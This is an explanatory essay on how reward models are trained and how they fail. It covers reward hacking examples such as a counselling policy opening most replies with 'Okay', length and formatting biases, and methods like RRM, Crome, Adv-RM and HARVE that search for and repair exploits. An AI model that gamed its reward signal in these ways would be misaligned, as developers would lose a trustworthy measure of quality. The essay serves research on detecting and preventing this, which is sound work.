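A reward model scores responses, and a developer uses the scores to train another model, such as a chatbot. Like a safety classifier, a reward model gives some bad text a good score. Training the chatbot pushes it towards whatever scores well, which exposes these mistakes. Before release, the developer can collect the bad responses that scored well and add them to the reward model's training data as adversarial inputs.

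### Learning from pairs of responses

Most reward models learn from preference pairs. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, links these choices to scores. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

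Write Δ for the preferred response's score minus the other's. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

L = −log σ(Δ).

Suppose a user asks why the sea is salty. Response A explains it correctly, response B is friendly but doesn't answer, and the rater picks A. If the reward model scores A at 0.5 and B at 1.0, the score difference Δ is −0.5, the predicted probability of the rater's choice is 38%, and the loss is 0.97. Training raises A's score and lowers B's. Once A scores 1.5 and B scores 0, the probability is 82% and the loss is 0.20.

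A reward model's score is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other responses to the same prompt, so adding 10 to the scores of two responses being compared would change nothing. A safety classifier, by contrast, can block everything that scores above a threshold.

The loss also does not capture why A was preferred. If A is both correct and longer, the pair supports "longer is better" as much as "correct is better". If 80% of the preferred responses in a dataset were longer, a reward model could reach 80% accuracy on it by always scoring the longer response higher.

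### How training finds the mistakes

The policy is the model trained on the reward model's scores. In GRPO, the algorithm that Ilin's team used on their generator, the policy writes several responses to the same prompt and becomes more likely to write those that score above the group's average. If the reward model slightly overrates a certain opening phrase, responses with that phrase beat the average a little more often, and the policy learns to use it more. In best-of-n, a simpler method, the developer samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, without training the policy.

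When a policy is optimised against a reward model, true quality usually improves for a while and then gets worse as the reward model's score keeps rising. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) calls this overoptimisation, and it is also known as reward hacking, especially when the policy exploits a particular shortcut. To measure it cheaply, researchers often use a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and train a smaller reward model on its preferences.

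In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) give a recent example that doesn't use a gold model. They trained an open Qwen model to act as a clinical counsellor, using a reward model trained on psychologists' preferences. The reward rose throughout 200 training steps, but the policy's score on MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental-health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. The share of replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In a second experiment, on story writing, nearly every story eventually contained the word "galactic".

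A rater would have no reason to reject a single reply that opens with "Okay". The fault appears only across many replies, so a reward model that scores one reply at a time can't detect it. But when the researchers scored several turns of a conversation, so that the reward model's input included the policy's earlier replies, quality still rose and then fell.

### Pairing responses across prompts

In ordinary training data, both responses address the prompt, so a reward model can often pick the preferred one without using the prompt. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, made this harder by pairing prompts with responses to other prompts. For each prompt, they took its own two responses and four more from two randomly chosen prompts. They labeled each of the prompt's own responses as better than any of the other four, and any two of those four as tied. Each original pair therefore yields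 8 new preference pairs and 6 ties, without new responses or human labels.

A long, neatly formatted response now wins under its own prompt and loses under the others, so its length and formatting no longer predict the result. The researchers kept mainly the new pairs that an existing reward model got wrong, which expanded the dataset from 700,000 to 2.4 million pairs.

The labelling rule can mislabel safety data. When a prompt asks for something harmful and the rejected response complies, a refusal borrowed from another harmful prompt may be the better answer, but the rule labels the harmful response as the winner. Such cases apparently did not dominate, because accuracy on safety questions rose from 78.5% to 83.9%.

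Those questions come from RewardBench, a standard collection of preference pairs for testing reward models. Average accuracy on it rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, although accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues also trained a policy with each reward model and compared each policy's answers with GPT-4's. The win rate rose only from 41.1% to 43.3%, but after adjusting for answer length it rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. The new policy's answers were over a quarter shorter, so its main improvement was doing about as well with less padding.

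The ties contributed little, since training with only the borrowed winners and losers gave almost the same policy results. The researchers trained each policy on a fixed set of its own earlier responses, which the reward model had ranked. This searches much less than hundreds of rounds of writing and scoring would, so the experiment can't show whether a longer search would have found new errors.

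### Requiring similar scores for paraphrases

A reward model that judges content should give nearly the same score to two wordings of the same response. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests this by altering RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which response is better, such as adding typos or paraphrasing both responses. In RewardBench's maths problems, every preferred solution puts its final answer in a box, while every rejected one puts it under a heading. Swapping the two formats could cut a reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so the model had partly relied on the format to identify the preferred solution.

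Their remedy uses responses that already have a quality score s. A language model paraphrases each response y into ỹ, and training minimises

(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))².

The first term pulls the score towards s, and the second pulls the two scores together. With α set to 10, as in the main experiments, a gap of 0.6 between the scores for the two wordings adds 3.6 to the loss, while missing the target score by 1 adds only 1. The table shows the effect on accuracy.

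| RewardBench subset | Original pairs, standard training | Original pairs, with the penalty | Altered pairs, standard training | Altered pairs, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

Accuracy on the original pairs fell in every subset. Wu and colleagues give more weight to the altered pairs, since a reward model can do well on the originals by learning their quirks. In the safety subset, accuracy fell on both the original and the altered pairs. The researchers suggest this happened because the training data had no explicit safety examples. A developer who wants a reward model for safety would need to add some.

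The penalty also helped with alterations that were nothing like paraphrases. On the hard chat questions, it halved the average drop in accuracy from the other alterations but hardly changed the drop from paraphrasing.

As a downstream test, the researchers used each reward model to pick the best of 64 responses, and also fine-tuned a policy on responses picked this way. Outputs obtained with the new reward model won up to 59% of comparisons against those obtained with the standard one. Llama-3-70B-Instruct judged the comparisons and had also written the paraphrases, so its judgements may have been biased towards the new reward model. Repeating the cycle of selection and fine-tuning brought no substantial further gain. The researchers did not look for new errors under longer training.

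### Editing one quality at a time

Paraphrasing trains a reward model to ignore differences in wording. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) adds examples that also train it to recognize the qualities that make an answer good. The method, called Crome, uses a language model to list the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy or relevance. The language model then rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse, changing as little else as possible. The reward model is trained to prefer the improved version to the original, and the original to the degraded version.

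An improved answer is often longer as well, so these pairs could strengthen a bias towards length. Crome therefore reuses the same two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither answer is relevant any more, so the reward model has to learn that the extra length alone earns nothing. For ties, the loss is

−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

which is lowest when the two scores are equal. (The paper's formula subtracts this term, which would reward unequal scores, but the explanation beside it makes clear that training should add it.)

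The researchers also tried edits that change only style, by rewriting the worse answer to match the better one's content while keeping its own style. These edits worked best on the altered pairs of reWordBench, while unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench. A style edit can accidentally change the content, which makes the tie label wrong. To avoid this, *DynaCF* (2026) changes surface features with fixed rules instead of letting a language model rewrite freely.

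With one common base model, Crome raised RewardBench accuracy from 81.2% to 87.8% overall, and from 77.5% to 87.1% on safety. RRM reached only 82.5% overall on the same training data, a much smaller gain than its developers had reported on their own data. But RRM did better than Crome on the hard chat questions in a version that scores each response separately.

Srivastava and colleagues tested the effect on responses only with best-of-n, in which the reward model picks one of n responses. When n was 4, Crome's picks beat the standard reward model's in 28% of comparisons and lost in 14%. When n was 32, they won 45% and lost 22%. Excluding ties, Crome won 67% of the time in both cases, so the larger sample mostly made ties rarer. On a set of harmful prompts, Crome's picks complied less often than the other reward models' picks, and they refused harmless prompts at a similar rate. Choosing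 among 32 responses is still a far shorter search than training a policy.

### A worked case of length bias

Suppose a developer finds three responses that gained reward by padding alone. As a simplified model of the fault, let the score be

r = q + bℓ,

where q is the true quality, ℓ is the length in hundreds of words, and b is 0.5 when it should be 0. A good 100-word answer with a quality of 2 gets 2.5. A poor 500-word answer with a quality of 1 gets 3.5, so the reward model prefers it.

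Adding many pairs in which a short, good answer is preferred to a long, poor one can overcorrect a reward model's bias toward length. These pairs lower b, the score added per 100 words, but nothing in them keeps b from falling below 0. If b reaches −0.5, a complete 500-word answer with a quality of 3 scores 0.5, while an incomplete 100-word answer with a quality of 2 scores 1.5.

A balanced set needs four answers to each question. A generator writes a good answer and a poor one, then pads a copy of each to 500 words without adding information. The four answers form six pairs.

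| Pair | Correct label | Current score difference |
|---|---|---|
| Good short, poor long | First wins | −1 |
| Good long, poor short | First wins | 3 |
| Good short, poor short | First wins | 1 |
| Good long, poor long | First wins | 1 |
| Good short, good long | Tie | −2 |
| Poor short, poor long | Tie | −2 |

The first row lowers b and the second raises it. These effects cancel at b = 0, where the ties also have their lowest loss. Length no longer predicts the winner, but longer answers are not penalised. Doing this for 500 questions gives 3,000 pairs. People should read a sample of them, because a generator asked to pad an answer may add a useful example, which makes the tie label wrong. The developer should also include questions that need a long answer, with the complete answer labelled better than a short one that leaves something out.

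*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an earlier study of two ways to remove length bias from reward models, one of which balanced the training data. Both reduced the link between length and reward, but they lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer.

The new pairs also don't correct other biases. If all four answers are plain paragraphs, they don't show whether the reward model overrates bullet points, confident language or technical terms. A policy that can no longer increase its reward by writing longer answers may start adding bullet points instead. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that this is a general risk because reward models usually rely on several correlated shortcuts.

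A developer can correct several known biases in a reward model at once. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) fine-tuned reward models on pairs designed to counter biases toward length, jargon and vagueness, and reduced all three while RewardBench accuracy stayed about the same. But someone had to identify those biases first. To find others, the developer can train a small policy on the corrected reward model, read the policy's highest-scoring responses, and have people rate a sample of them without seeing the scores.

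### Searching for bad responses that score well

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, automated the search with a method called Adv-RM. They trained a policy to find responses that one reward model rates highly and a second rates badly. The attacker's reward is

r₁(x, y) − λr₂(x, y),

provided that the first reward model, the target, scores the response above what an ordinary model's responses get on average. Otherwise the attacker gets a much lower reward.

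With λ = 10, one of the values the researchers tried, gibberish that scores 1.2 from the target and −1.5 from the second reward model gives the attacker a reward of 16.2. A good answer that scores 1.2 and 1.0 gives it −8.8. The second reward model provides the independent check that Ilin's generator lacked when it learned to write mislabelled examples. But gibberish that both reward models score at 1.2 gives the attacker −10.8, so it learns to avoid the mistakes that the two models share, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

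The attacker found a different fault in each of three leading reward models. One gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, another didn't penalize gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the third rewarded responses without punctuation. Human judges confirmed between 79% and 100% of the attacks, depending on the reward model. Attacks on one reward model rarely worked on another, so a developer can't rely on attacks found on other models.

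To repair a reward model, the researchers paired each adversarial response with an ordinary one that scored above average, and labelled the ordinary one as preferred. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data and retrained the reward model from scratch. Adding more pairs made the resulting policy worse, probably because the attacks were too similar. After a second round, the attack no longer worked.

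RewardBench accuracy rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, but the policy trained on the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as one trained on the old model. In the experiments with a gold reward model, the policy's best quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that quality started to decline later. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

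*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports an even clearer case in which a reward model's test performance did not predict its usefulness for training. Its most heavily adversarially trained reward model had a higher loss on held-out preference data than the ordinary one, but a language-model judge preferred the policies trained with it. A developer choosing by held-out loss would therefore have picked the worse reward model for training policies.

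*HARVE* (2026) offers a cheaper repair that needs no retraining. In many reward models, the last step multiplies a list of internal numbers h by a list of weights w to get the score, w·h. From a small set of good and exploitative responses, HARVE estimates the directions in h that the exploits use, and removes the part of w that lies along them. For a single direction u of length 1, the new weights are

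w′ = w − (w·u)u.

The paper reports that this beats fine-tuning across eight reward models. The test has 1,203 pairs covering 13 known patterns of reward hacking, so it does not measure resistance to new patterns that a policy might learn.

### What the policy finds after a repair

During the counselling experiment, a language model had read samples of the policy's replies and listed 20 habits that the reward model seemed to encourage. Baldo and colleagues used the replies to build about 15,000 new pairs. In each pair, the preferred reply showed none of the listed habits and had a high score from the original reward model, while the rejected reply showed at least one habit. They added these pairs to the original 30,000 or so and trained a new reward model.

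The reward model's accuracy on test pairs was 78.6%, compared with 78.5% before. When they trained a policy on it, the reward rose steadily while the MindEval score rose and then fell, as before. This time, the language model listed mostly different habits.

This is direct evidence that a policy can find new errors after a developer fixes the known ones, though it comes from one repair of one private reward model. Some of the difference between the two lists may be due to chance, since the language model sampled different replies. How the researchers chose the preferred replies may also have contributed. A reply can score highly because of a habit that nobody has listed yet, and the new pairs would then teach the reward model to favour that habit. Psychologists could have chosen the preferred replies instead, which would have removed this problem but cost much more.

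The researchers recommend correcting the reward during training instead. Every five steps, a language model looks for new habits in the replies and adds them to a list. A judge subtracts 0.5 from a reply's reward for each listed habit it shows. With the original reward model, this raised the final MindEval score from 3.37 to 3.80. The correction can start only after a habit has appeared, and the judge has to read every reply.

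### Whether repeated rounds converge

A developer can also alternate between training the policy and collecting fresh human preferences on its latest responses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) estimates the benefit. Let d measure how far the policy has moved from its starting point (the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions). If the developer retrains the reward model at k equal stages, the true reward is

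R = d(α − β log d + β log k),

where α and β are constants estimated from experiments. For illustration, take α = 1 and β = 0.25. With a single reward model (k = 1), R peaks at about 5 when d is 20 and falls to 3.1 when d is 40. With two stages, R at the same distance is 10.0, and with four it is 17.0. Each doubling of the number of stages adds the same amount, so every extra stage helps less than the one before.

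The formula treats α and β as constant across stages, and the paper predicts that it will fail when k is large. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds against a gold reward model. Overoptimisation decreased from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained.

Adv-RM's attack stopped working after two rounds, but this shows convergence against only one kind of attacker and doesn't rule out exploits that both reward models miss. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a policy and a reward model that learn only from each other can settle on shared errors. It recommends adding outside preference data or a competitive opponent to the loop.

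### The policy as an attacker

The policy acts as the attacker of a reward model and gets an exact score for every attempt, whereas a person attacking a safety classifier from outside the company usually learns only whether an attempt got through. The counselling policy generated 512 replies at each of 200 steps, or 102,400 in total. That is about half the number of queries that bounty hunters sent to Anthropic's final classifier system, and training adjusted the policy to the scores throughout. The local-neighbourhood assumption is especially fragile here because each update moves the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates.

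Ordinary policy training exposes only some of a reward model's errors, because a good response is often the easiest way for the policy to get a high score. Bukharin and colleagues compared a deliberately overtrained policy with their dedicated attacker. With a gold reward model, the overtrained policy produced successful attacks on about 8% of test prompts, while the attacker succeeded on all of them. Much of the overtrained policy's output was still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. A developer who fixes only the errors that ordinary training exposes will miss many that a deliberate search can find.

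A jailbreak that a safety classifier misses helps only the people who know about it, but a habit that the policy learns from a faulty reward model reaches every user of the finished chatbot.

When a reward model is used for training, the attacker is the policy being trained, and the developer controls it. The developer can log every attempt, stop the run, limit how far the policy moves from its starting point, or return to a version saved before quality fell. A reward model used only for training has to withstand the policy until the run ends, whereas a safety classifier has to withstand attackers for as long as the service runs. The developer can therefore aim for a specific target, such as 200 steps without a decline in independently measured quality. The test has to be repeated for a longer run, a new starting model or a different set of prompts, because each changes how the policy searches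 for errors in the reward model.
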